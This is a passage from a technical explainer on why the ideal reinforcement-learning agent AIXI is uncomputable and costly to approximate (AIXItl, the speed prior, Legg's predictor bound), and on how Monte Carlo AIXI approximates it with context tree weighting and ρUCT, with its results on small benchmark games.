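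The two columns differ because of ties between actions. To choose between two actions, an algorithm compares estimates that converge to their true values. If the true values differ, one estimate eventually stays ahead. If they are equal, the estimates can overtake each other forever, so the algorithm's choice may never settle. An algorithm that accepts a small loss ε can keep its current choice until another action's estimate exceeds it by a set margin. Because the estimates converge, this can happen only finitely many times. Little is lost this way, since ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime at any computable rate.

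With an infinite horizon, the original definition adds a further level of uncomputability because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts, as if the world had ended. Hutter's 2005 definition counts rewards only in futures that continue forever, so an algorithm has to work out which ones do. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows the original definition takes the 0.01, because it ignores rewards in futures that end. Leike and Hutter revised the definition to count every reward the agent receives, which gave them an ε-optimal AIXI that has an infinite horizon and is limit-computable.

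They nevertheless state flatly in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable and that finite computation cannot approximate it. But Veness and colleagues call AIXI "only asymptotically computable", and Hutter's explanation of that phrase in 2000 sounds like limit-computability: an algorithm can produce trial actions that eventually converge to the correct one, but we can never be sure that it has reached the correct action.

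The two claims are about different versions of the agent. Veness and colleagues use a finite horizon, for which AIXI's values are limit-computable. The algorithm's trial action eventually settles unless several actions are tied for best, in which case it may keep switching among them, so their phrase is right in substance. The phrase is wrong for the original definition, which has an infinite horizon, because Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines even an ε-optimal AIXI is not limit-computable. For an exactly optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime, their theorems rule out computability but leave limit-computability open, so their abstract claims more than they prove.

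Limit-computability has little practical value. No general formula for how long to wait can exist, because anyone who had one could wait that long and read off the answer, which would make AIXI computable. Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

The logical obstacle to computing AIXI comes from learning. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent already knows the true environment, and that environment never ends, an ordinary computer can calculate an ε-optimal policy, provided the discounting of future rewards is also computable. Planning is then possible in principle, but it requires an enormous amount of computation.

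### The cost of looking ahead

Expectimax has to consider every possible action and percept at every step. With |A| actions, |X| percepts and m steps, this takes time of order |A × X|^m, which Veness and colleagues consider unacceptable for all but tiny values of m.

An agent with 4 actions and 24-bit percepts, each holding as much data as one pixel of an ordinary colour image, has 4 × 2²⁴ = 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible action-percept pairs at each step. Looking four steps ahead produces up to 2¹⁰⁴ branches, about 2 × 10³¹. A machine that examined 10¹⁸ branches per second would need more than 600,000 years to choose one action. The number of branches may be smaller, since the agent can skip percepts to which its model assigns zero probability.

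More computing power helps this agent very little. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold per year. At that rate, the agent would need almost eight years of progress to look one step further ahead.

Planning with a mixture of models takes more computation than planning with one. Hutter considered a computable version of AIXI that keeps the expectimax search but restricts the mixture to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Each cycle then takes computation time of order |A × X|^m × 2^l × t. Hutter rejected this design partly because of the computation time and partly because it is guaranteed to match only other agents that plan by brute force, and a brute-force chess program plays very poorly when given a reasonable amount of time.

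### AIXItl

Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, searches through agents instead of environments. The candidates are programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every candidate outputs an action and a rating, which is an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl performs the action with the highest rating. Without further rules, a candidate that chooses bad actions could be selected in every cycle by giving itself a huge rating.

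Hutter prevents this with mathematical proofs. Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks every string of l_P bits to see whether it is a valid proof that some program's ratings never exceed the reward the program can expect under the universal mixture. It keeps only the programs that have such a proof and are short enough. In each cycle, it feeds the history to all of them and runs each for up to t steps. A program that runs out of time gets a rating of 0. Hutter calls this a "best vote" because the program with the highest rating chooses the action, regardless of how many others agree.

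A program can keep its rating from exceeding the true value by simulating some of the environments for a limited time and counting only the reward it has found so far. With more time, the rating gets closer to the true value, just as a computer can approach AIXI's sum from below. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as l, t and l_P increase.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is at least as high, in every cycle and after every history, as that of any program within the three limits. His rough conclusion that AIXItl solves any AI problem with a computable solution is too generous, because the theorem compares ratings, not rewards. Suppose one program would collect a reward of 0.9 but can only justify a rating of 0.4, while another would collect 0.6 and can justify a rating of 0.6. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter acknowledges that a program might produce good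 actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. For example, a trained neural network normally comes with no proof of how much reward it will collect, so AIXItl would not follow it.

Another weakness Hutter mentions is that the winning candidate can change from one cycle to the next, so each candidate must be able to continue plans that others started. In chess, for example, it is usually very hard to take over another player's game halfway through.

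The computation per cycle is of order 2^l × t. A limit of l = 1,000 bits allows programs of up to 125 bytes, about as much data as twenty words of English. The factor 2^l is then about 10³⁰¹, and even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take three centuries to grow by that factor. Before the first cycle, the search for proofs of up to l_P bits requires further computation of order l_P² × 2^(l_P). A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, so this search takes longer than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime.

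AIXI's definition ignores how long a program runs, which matters for tasks such as breaking public-key encryption. Someone who wants to read a message encrypted this way has to find the prime factors of a very large number. A short program can do this by trying all the possibilities, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt such messages. AIXItl has to do the factoring in its preparation time, and Hutter writes that no practical amount of preparation would be enough.

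### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives a method that avoids the factor 2^l but has an even larger constant. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that a problem is well-defined in this sense if one can formally prove that a solution is correct and prove a limit on its running time that is quick to compute.

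Hutter's algorithm improves on Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number. Levin search runs all programs at once, gives each l-bit program a fraction 2^(−l) of the time, and stops at the first answer that passes the check. If the best program is l bits long, the search therefore takes up to 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer. Many problems have no easy check, so Hutter's algorithm looks for proofs about the programs instead.

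The user supplies a program that solves the problem, perhaps slowly. Three processes then run side by side:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and picks out those which show that some program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a certain time.
- Process B also gets 10%. It calculates these time limits for the input in question and records which program has the lowest.
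- Process C gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then restarts with 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program whenever B has found one.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x satisfies

$$T(x)\;\le\;5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where t_p(x) is the proven limit on p's running time and time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The numbers d_p and c_p do not depend on the input. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a proof, even if nobody has ever discovered that program.

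Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes a constant multiple of n^2.81 steps. A method that takes only a constant multiple of n² log n steps may exist. If it does, and can be proved to work within that time, Hutter's algorithm will take at most five times as long once n is large enough.

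The constant c_p makes this useless in practice. For a proof of L bits, it is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², or about 10³⁰⁹ steps when L is only 1,000, excluding another constant that Hutter does not calculate. The ordinary method would be faster for every table with fewer than 10¹⁰² rows. On any input that fits in a real computer, process A finds nothing in time and process C runs the original program, so the user gets the same answer up to five times more slowly.

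Hutter calls the constant factors in the running time tremendous and warns that the usual notation, which ignores them, can be severely misleading. He thinks better theorem provers might reduce them. He also says the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

### The speed prior

Another approach is to change the prior so that slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), postulating that the total probability of everything that takes longer than a time t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. The definition uses a hypothetical computer that runs all programs in phases, each about twice as long as the one before. Phase i has a weight of 2^(−i), so a program that needs twice as long to print a string finishes one phase later and loses about half its weight.

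The speed prior removes the logical obstacle because the phases after the twentieth have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, less than one millionth, so a computer can stop there with a known limit on the error. Under Solomonoff's prior, a program that has been silent for a billion steps may still add a large weight. *The New AI*, Schmidhuber's later overview, describes a computable prediction method based on the speed prior. It does almost as well as a predictor that has the true probabilities, as long as the data come from a source that satisfies the same postulate.

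Prediction still takes a lot of computation. A prediction is a ratio of two probabilities, and both shrink as the history grows, so the computer has to run more phases to keep the ratio accurate. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant of the speed prior that learns to predict data from any probability rule that can be estimated in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. The paper proves that no algorithm can compute this prior in polynomial time. Its own algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2^(2^n) steps for n bits of data, or about 10³⁰⁸ steps for 10 bits. If a fast program generates the data, exponential time is enough. Schmidhuber's original speed prior is not computable in polynomial time either. It can predict sequences that a deterministic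 program produces in polynomial time, but the paper leaves open whether it can also predict random ones.

The speed prior also assumes that the world is probably easy to compute. Hutter points out that some realistic environments are hard to compute, such as the chemistry of biological molecules or a strong opponent in a game. An agent with a speed prior initially assigns such environments low probability. It would still need a planning method, because changing the prior does not shrink the expectimax tree.

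### Powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's theory fits in a few lines. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg showed that no computable predictor can be both as simple and almost as general, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data and only has to stop making mistakes eventually.

For every computable predictor, there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each bit it predicts. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor of about 500 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 500 bits. Any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

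Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. It contains a number h, which counts the programs of at most n bits that print forever. The predictor runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols, then uses one that agrees with the data to make its prediction. For n = 1,000, this takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Nearly all of those bits encode h, and no algorithm can calculate h for every n, since that would solve the halting problem, which also makes AIXI uncomputable. A designer would therefore have to put h in by hand, with no general way of obtaining it.

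In any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a limit on n above which no one can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Legg puts the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and he extends the result to reinforcement learning because an agent has to predict its rewards.

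The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because the sequences behind it are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit can be computed within 2ⁿ steps, and the limit could just as well be 2^(2^n). No physical process that a person could watch to the end would exceed such limits, so one simple program is general enough for every sequence that anyone could ever generate. However, it runs all programs of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to about 10⁶⁰ steps after only 100 bits of data.

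Legg's argument also applies if one measures a predictor's complexity by its running time. Printing the opposite of a prediction takes hardly longer than making it, so a predictor that spends t steps on each bit fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more than t steps per bit to generate. AIXItl's program can be very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of its three limits, but an environment can defeat it in the same way, by simulating it and doing the opposite, using about as much computation as AIXItl does.

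### What the costs rule out

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable applies to every algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. The figures of 2¹⁰⁴ branches, 2^l × t steps per cycle and a constant of 10³⁰⁹ apply only to particular procedures, which go through every future, every short program or every proof. Those procedures are too slow for any computer that anyone could build, but their running times are not lower limits on the computation needed to act well in an unfamiliar environment. Similarly, the ordinary method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Strassen found a method that takes fewer for large n.

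Leike and Hutter cite some independent evidence that planning is hard for any algorithm. When an agent sees only part of its situation, deciding whether any policy can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. But this is a worst-case result, and an algorithm can fail on contrived environments and still do well on most others. Monte Carlo AIXI relies on this when it samples possible futures with ρUCT and averages over a much smaller class of models with CTW. We therefore can't infer how well such an agent will perform from how much computation brute force needs.

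## How does Monte Carlo AIXI approximate the ideal?

AIXI's equation combines a mixture over all programs, which is uncomputable, with expectimax, which takes far too long to compute. Monte Carlo AIXI (MC-AIXI) keeps the form of the equation and replaces each part with an algorithm that runs on an ordinary workstation. For prediction, Veness and colleagues use context tree weighting (CTW), which computes an exact Bayesian average over a much smaller class of models. For planning, they use ρUCT, a tree search that samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures.

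### Predicting one bit

MC-AIXI writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the string one bit at a time. The simplest way to predict a bit is to count the earlier ones. After a zeros and b ones, the KT estimator (named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, who published it in 1981) gives

$$\Pr(\text{next bit}=1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

With no data, the estimated probability of a 1 is 1/2. After a single 1 it is 3/4, and after nine ones and no zeros it is 0.95. The formula is itself a Bayesian average over every possible bias of a coin, with a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so one surprising bit can't permanently eliminate a model, whereas it would eliminate one of AIXI's deterministic programs.

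The KT estimator ignores the order of the bits. After 01010101, it has counted four of each and predicts a 1 with probability 1/2, although the bits alternate. A prediction suffix tree solves this by making a separate prediction for each recent context. The tree branches on the last bit, and each branch either ends in a leaf or splits again on the bit before that. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the tree has three leaves, for histories that end in 1, in 10 and in 00. The history 1110 ends in 10, so the tree uses the probability stored at that leaf and predicts a 1 with probability 0.3. To learn these probabilities from data, the agent puts a KT estimator at each leaf and updates it only with the bits that follow that leaf's context.

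### Averaging over all the trees

The agent doesn't know which tree suits its environment, so it averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. The prior weight of a tree comes from a code for its shape. Starting at the root, the code has a 1 for every split and a 0 for every leaf, except that leaves at depth D need no symbol because they cannot split. A tree M whose code has Γ(M) symbols gets a weight of 2^(−Γ(M)). With D = 3, the code of the three-leaf tree is 10100, so its weight is 1/32. A tree that never splits has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. The weights of all the trees add up to exactly 1.

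This prior plays the same role as 2^(−K) in AIXI, since each extra symbol in the description halves the weight. But there are too many trees to update one at a time. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, then 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 2 to 5, and each further level roughly squares the number. Veness and colleagues used depths of up to 96 bits, for which the number of trees has about 10²⁸ digits. For a maximum depth D, updating each tree separately would take on the order of 2^(2^D) steps for every bit.

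CTW produces the same average with a number of steps of order D. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, devised it to compress data, a task that depends on predicting the next bit well. The method stores a single tree that splits everywhere down to depth D. Each node n keeps KT(n), the probability that a KT estimator gives to all the bits that have followed that node's context. From the bottom up, each node then gets a weighted probability:

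$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

where n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. At depth D there is nothing below, so P is simply KT.

The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split. The value at each child node is an average over smaller trees, so multiplying the two values gives every combination of left and right subtrees. With D = 2, each of the two nodes below the root contributes two terms, so their product has four. Not splitting at the root adds a fifth, which makes one term for each tree. The value at the root is therefore the probability of all the data so far, averaged over all the trees, with each weighted by its prior.

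A new bit has only one context of each length, so it changes only the D + 1 nodes on a single path from the root to the bottom. With D = 96, the computer updates 97 nodes and gets the exact average over all those trees.

### A worked example with two trees

With D = 1 there are only two trees. The unsplit tree has one set of counts for all bits, and the split tree has separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Each tree's code is one symbol long, so each has a prior weight of 1/2.

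Suppose the history starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and then the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 arrive. The two trees give each of them these probabilities:

| Bit that arrives | Unsplit tree | Split tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| All four (product) | 3/128 | 9/64 |

The third row shows the difference. By then the unsplit tree has counted one 1 and one 0, so it predicts 1/2. The split tree uses only the bits that have followed a 0, so far a single 1, and predicts 3/4.

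The value at the root is 21/256, the average of the two products. The split tree contributes six times as much as the unsplit tree, so its posterior weight is 6/7. The last bit was a 0, and both earlier zeros were followed by a 1, so the split tree now predicts a 1 with probability 5/6. The unsplit tree predicts a 1 with probability 1/2. The weighted average is 6/7 × 5/6 + 1/7 × 1/2 = 11/14, or about 79%.

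CTW gets the same result, 11/14, without computing the posterior weights. It calculates what the root's value would be if another 1 arrived (33/512) and divides that by the current value (21/256).

### Actions and percepts

An agent has to predict the percepts that follow its actions, but it doesn't have to predict the actions, so Veness and colleagues add each action's bits to the history without updating any counts. The trees can still use the action as context for predicting the next percept. They can learn, for example, that a reward usually follows one action and not another. The reward is encoded in some of the percept's bits, and the agent learns to predict it in the same way as the observation.

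*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper, used one tree for all the bits. This can lose information, because the last bit of an observation and the first bit of a reward may have the same recent context. A single tree then mixes their counts even though the bits mean different things.

The factored version, FAC-CTW, keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept. The tree for the first bit uses the last D bits of the history as context. Each later tree uses those same D bits plus the earlier bits of the current percept, so the second tree uses D + 1 bits. The prior weight of a combination of trees is the product of their separate weights, so the average over all combinations is also a product, and the computer can update each tree separately.

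Putting this mixture into AIXI's equation changes only the last sum, which becomes

$$\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m\mid M,a_1\ldots a_m)$$

where M now stands for a combination of trees, one per percept bit, and Γ(M) is the total length of their codes. AIXI has every computable environment there, with a weight of 2^(−K).

CTW computes that last sum quickly and exactly. The time it takes per cycle doesn't grow with the length of the history, so the agent can run for millions of cycles without slowing down, although the trees take up more memory as new contexts appear. CTW doesn't reduce the computation needed for the sums and maxima of expectimax.

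### Planning by sampling

ρUCT generalises an algorithm called UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in 2006. Their starting point was that a search wastes most of its effort on actions that are clearly bad. If it could rule out half the actions at every step, a search ten steps deep would take only 1/1,024 of the work. UCT therefore treats each decision as a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs, and spends more of its samples on the ones that have paid well.

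UCT works with states, such as positions in a game. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no list of states, so ρUCT instead uses the whole history and a model ρ that can generate percepts. In MC-AIXI, ρ is the FAC-CTW mixture, which generates a percept by sampling its bits one by one from the trees.

The search tree has decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the model picks a percept. They correspond to the maxima and the sums in expectimax. Each node stores the number of times the search has visited it and the average reward that followed. One simulation has four phases:

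- Selection. Starting from the present history, the search follows the tree downward. It picks actions by the formula below and draws percepts from the model.
- Expansion. When it comes to a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
- Simulation. From there to the horizon, it picks actions at random and continues to draw percepts from the model. This gives a rough estimate of what the new node is worth.
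- Backup. It adds the reward from the imagined future to the average of every node it passed through, and raises their visit counts by one.

The agent repeats this until its time runs out and then compares the averages of the actions at the root. It can stop at any moment and still have an answer, though more time would improve it. It can also keep the part of the tree that matches what actually happens and reuse it in the next cycle.

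During selection, ρUCT takes the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here V̂(ha) is the average reward that has followed action a at history h, T is the number of visits, and m is the number of steps left. Each reward lies between α and β, so dividing by m(β − α) puts different tasks on the same scale. The search treats an untried action as infinitely good, so it tries every action at least once.

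The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size. Suppose the search has visited a decision 100 times, taking action A 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6 and action B 10 times with an average of 0.4. If C is 1, the totals are 0.83 for A and 1.08 for B, so the search tries B again. If C is 0.2, the totals are 0.65 and 0.54, so it chooses A. A low C produces deep, narrow trees that concentrate on the best-looking plan, while a high C produces shallow, bushy ones. Either way, the bonus for a neglected action keeps growing slowly, so the search eventually returns to it.

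The average at a node includes the rewards of every action tried there, whereas expectimax uses only the value of the best one. The average is still useful because the search takes the best-looking action more and more often, which pulls the average towards that action's value.

The savings come mainly from sampling percepts instead of enumerating them. Veness and colleagues' largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its surroundings, with 4 actions, 24-bit percepts and a horizon of four steps. Full expectimax has up to 2¹⁰⁴ branches at that horizon, whereas the agent sampled 500 futures per cycle while learning. Sampling works best when the model assigns high probability to only a few percepts, because the same ones then recur and the search can build a deep tree on top of them. If almost every simulated percept is new, the search rarely returns to the same node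 and estimates little more than how well each first action does when random actions follow it.

### Learning inside an imagined future

During a simulation, the agent also updates its model with each imagined percept, as it would with a real one, which lets the search account for the value of information. In the two-button example, A pays 0.5 and B has a 1/3 chance of being the button that always pays 1. If the model stayed fixed during the search, every imagined press of B would have an independent 1/3 chance of paying, so B would look worse than A at any horizon. With updating, once an imagined press of B pays 1, the model predicts that B will always pay, so later presses of B in that simulation also pay 1. With three or more steps left, these later rewards make B worth testing.

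After each simulation, the agent has to remove the imagined percepts from its model, or it would treat its own guesses as evidence. Veness and colleagues do this by going through the simulated bits in reverse order and undoing each update, which is faster than copying all the trees beforehand or rebuilding them from the real history. In the Pac-Man game, one simulation changes about 10,000 nodes in the 24 trees, so 500 simulations make about 5 million changes, all of which the agent undoes before it acts.

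### Does the search find the best action?

Veness and colleagues state that ρUCT is consistent. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the probability that its estimate is within any chosen margin of the expectimax value approaches 1, and the probability that it chooses a suboptimal action approaches 0. The result assumes a finite horizon and a suitable value of C. It applies only to the search, so ρUCT approaches the best plan according to the model, and that plan may be poor if the model is wrong.

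They didn't prove this themselves, but treated each history as a state and applied a theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári, who gave only a sketch of a proof. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in that sketch. The exploration bonus comes from the theory of slot machines whose payoffs are independent and whose odds never change. In a tree, an action's payoff depends on which actions the search chooses further down, and those choices change as the search proceeds. The theorem requires the average payoffs to settle down at an exponential rate even so, which Shah and colleagues point out is unlikely even for ordinary slot machines. *POLY-HOOT*, a paper on planning in continuous spaces, also concludes that the original analysis is unlikely to hold in general.

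ρUCT may still converge to the right answer despite this gap, and the gap may be easy to repair. MC-AIXI uses an older search bonus, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of visits. Shah and colleagues prove convergence for a search whose bonus grows with the fourth root of the number of visits, in tasks with discounted rewards and no fixed end. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, prove consistency for tasks with a bounded horizon, which is closer to what ρUCT needs.

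Convergence in the limit also doesn't guarantee that UCT converges quickly. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos devised a task that misleads it. The agent makes up to D decisions, and at each one it can stop or go on. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of almost 1, and the reward for stopping falls by 1/D at each later decision, but going on to the end gives a reward of 1. Until the search first reaches the end, all its samples make going on look like a mistake.

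In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) calculate how long this takes, correcting an oversight in the earlier proof. The search continues past a decision only if the bonus outweighs a difference of at least 1/D. Since the bonus depends on the number of visits to that decision only through a logarithm, a path that has had k visits needs about e^(k/2D²) visits to the decision above it. The same applies at each level above, so the exponentials are nested. For 16 decisions, their inequalities imply more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ simulations before UCT first reaches the end, whereas trying every sequence of 16 choices would take only 65,536. Even with a larger bonus of the kind that repairs the convergence proof, the number is doubly exponential in D.

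This is a contrived worst case that depends on the search revisiting outcomes it has already evaluated. The problem is also mild for short plans, since the inequalities require only 2,048 simulations for 12 decisions. The depth at which it starts in ρUCT depends on C and on how the rewards are scaled. But a designer who gave MC-AIXI a much longer horizon could not rely on the consistency theorem to guarantee that the search would find a good plan in any reasonable time.

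### The complete agent and what it gives up

In each cycle, MC-AIXI runs ρUCT from its current history to estimate each action's value. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it takes a random one. It then receives a percept and uses it to update its context trees.

| | AIXI | MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | all computable environments | suffix trees over the last 32 to 96 bits |
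| Prior weight | 2^(−K) | 2^(−Γ) |
| Horizon | the rest of its life | 2 to 12 steps |
| Search | every possible future | a limited number of sampled futures |
| Exploration | planned, when it is worth the cost | mostly forced random actions |

Veness and colleagues chose these figures as settings for their tests. They adjusted the depth, the horizon and the amount of exploration to each task, so their agent needs tuning, which Hutter claims AIXI does not.

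Monte Carlo AIXI loses the most by using suffix trees as its models instead of programs. A suffix tree can represent any dependence on recent bits, but a rule that takes only a short program can require a huge tree. Suppose each new bit copies the one 50 places earlier. A short program can do this, so AIXI would soon discover the rule. A suffix tree can reach the 50th bit only by splitting on the 49 bits in between, so it needs 2⁵⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁵, and the agent has to learn the right prediction separately at each one. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would need a prohibitive amount of experience whenever the right tree is large, and they call it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

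The limit on depth also restricts the agent's memory. In Pac-Man, a cycle takes 26 bits including the action, so a context of 96 bits covers less than four cycles. The counts in the trees summarise everything the agent has experienced, but its predictions can't depend on whether a particular event happened ten cycles ago unless the context still contains some trace of it.

Veness and colleagues suggest relaxing this by replacing the last D bits with any D yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the agent has ever picked up a key. The computation stays the same, so CTW remains fast, but someone has to come up with useful questions, whereas AIXI's mixture already includes every computable one.

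The short horizon removes most of AIXI's ability to plan its exploration. In the two-button example, an agent that looks four steps ahead will test B if the program in which B is good is one bit longer than its rival. If that program is two bits longer, the agent gains nothing from the test. AIXI with a million steps left would still test B if the program were 19 bits longer.

Veness and colleagues make the agent take random actions, with a probability that shrinks over time. In Pac-Man, the probability starts at 99.99%, falls to 37% after 100,000 cycles and is below 0.005% after a million. They argue that a little planning is often enough once the agent knows how its environment works, and that random actions let it learn this with little computation. But the agent takes these actions without considering danger, whereas AIXI avoids a suspected trap if the expected loss is too great. Veness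 and colleagues list the need for forced exploration as one of their agent's two main limitations, along with its restricted class of models.

### The guarantees that remain

MC-AIXI's guarantees hold for environments that are stationary and n-Markov. An environment is stationary if its rules never change, and n-Markov if the next percept depends only on the current action and the last n cycles. A maze with fixed walls meets both conditions if the agent can tell where it is from its last few percepts. It would not be n-Markov if a lever pulled more than n cycles ago could have locked a door without the agent perceiving it.

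Veness and colleagues prove that if the context is deep enough to cover those n cycles, the total squared prediction error grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cycles. This is weaker than AIXI's guarantee that total error stays below a fixed limit, because the KT estimators keep refining their probabilities and never get them exactly right. The average error per cycle still goes to zero.

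The squared errors in the agent's estimate of how much reward a policy will bring also add up to a total that grows at most logarithmically with the agent's lifetime. This bound grows with the cube of the horizon, so looking twice as far ahead makes it eight times as large.

To draw conclusions about the agent's actions, Veness and colleagues need a third condition, that the environment is ergodic. This means that some policy can bring about every possible run of n cycles infinitely often. Such an environment is equivalent to one with finitely many states and no permanent mistakes, where an agent that plans like AIXI becomes optimal. They prove that the agent's average reward gets arbitrarily close to the best possible if it plans to the end of its life and that life is long enough.

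They then combine this theorem with the consistency of ρUCT to argue that MC-AIXI itself approaches optimal behaviour in these environments, but concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem covers a mixture whose models can be listed one after another, but a KT estimator averages over a continuous range of probabilities, which cannot be listed this way. They answer that a very fine grid of probabilities would behave almost identically, and that a computer rounds its numbers to such a grid anyway.

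That answer is reasonable, but the theorem also requires a horizon that reaches the end of the agent's life, which Veness and colleagues say isn't feasible even with sampling. The agent they ran looked no more than 12 steps ahead and relied on random actions for most of its exploration, so how well it acts has to be tested by experiment.

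## How well did Monte Carlo AIXI perform?

MC-AIXI learned to score at or near the best possible average on eight small games and puzzles, and to play a restricted version of Pac-Man fairly well. Veness and colleagues released their first results in 2009, revised them in 2010 and published them in a journal in 2011.

### The tests

There were nine tasks, and the agent started each one without knowing its rules:

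- 1d maze: four cells in a row, of which the third pays 1. Every cell looks the same.
- Cheese Maze: a mouse searches for cheese and perceives only which neighbouring cells are walls, so several places look alike.
- Tiger: one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other hides gold (+10). Listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.
- Extended Tiger: the agent starts in a chair. It must stand up before it can open a door, but listening works only while it is seated. The gold is worth 30.
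- 4×4 Grid: the bottom right corner pays 1 and sends the agent to a random other cell. Again, every cell looks the same.
- TicTacToe: the opponent moves at random, and an illegal move costs more than a lost game.
- Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors: the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock.
- Kuhn Poker: a betting game with three cards, against an opponent whose strategy is a game-theoretic equilibrium.
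- Pac-Man: a version in which the agent sees only part of the maze.

Veness and colleagues point out that for the standard benchmarks among these, the best policy is not difficult to find once the rules are known. The agent had to learn the rules and a good policy together.

During the learning phase of each test, the agent took many random actions to build up its model. At various points, Veness and colleagues switched off the random actions and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. They ran every test on a workstation with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

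### Results on the eight small tasks

The table lists the resources MC-AIXI needed for near-optimal play and the reward per cycle it earned with them. The last column gives the reward when a simpler planner replaced ρUCT.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
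| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 Grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn Poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are easy to check by hand. In the 1d maze, the agent cannot stay in the rewarded cell, so it can earn at most 1 every second cycle. In the 4×4 Grid, a player who alternates between moving right and down reaches the corner in about 4.1 moves on average, which gives 0.24 per move. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the best strategy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This earns 0.25 per round, the same as MC-AIXI's score.

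In Tiger, the best plan is to listen until the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by two. An agent that does this picks the right door 97% of the time and averages a reward of about 1.08 per cycle, including the penalties for listening. MC-AIXI averaged 1.12, but a difference this small can easily be luck over 5,000 cycles.

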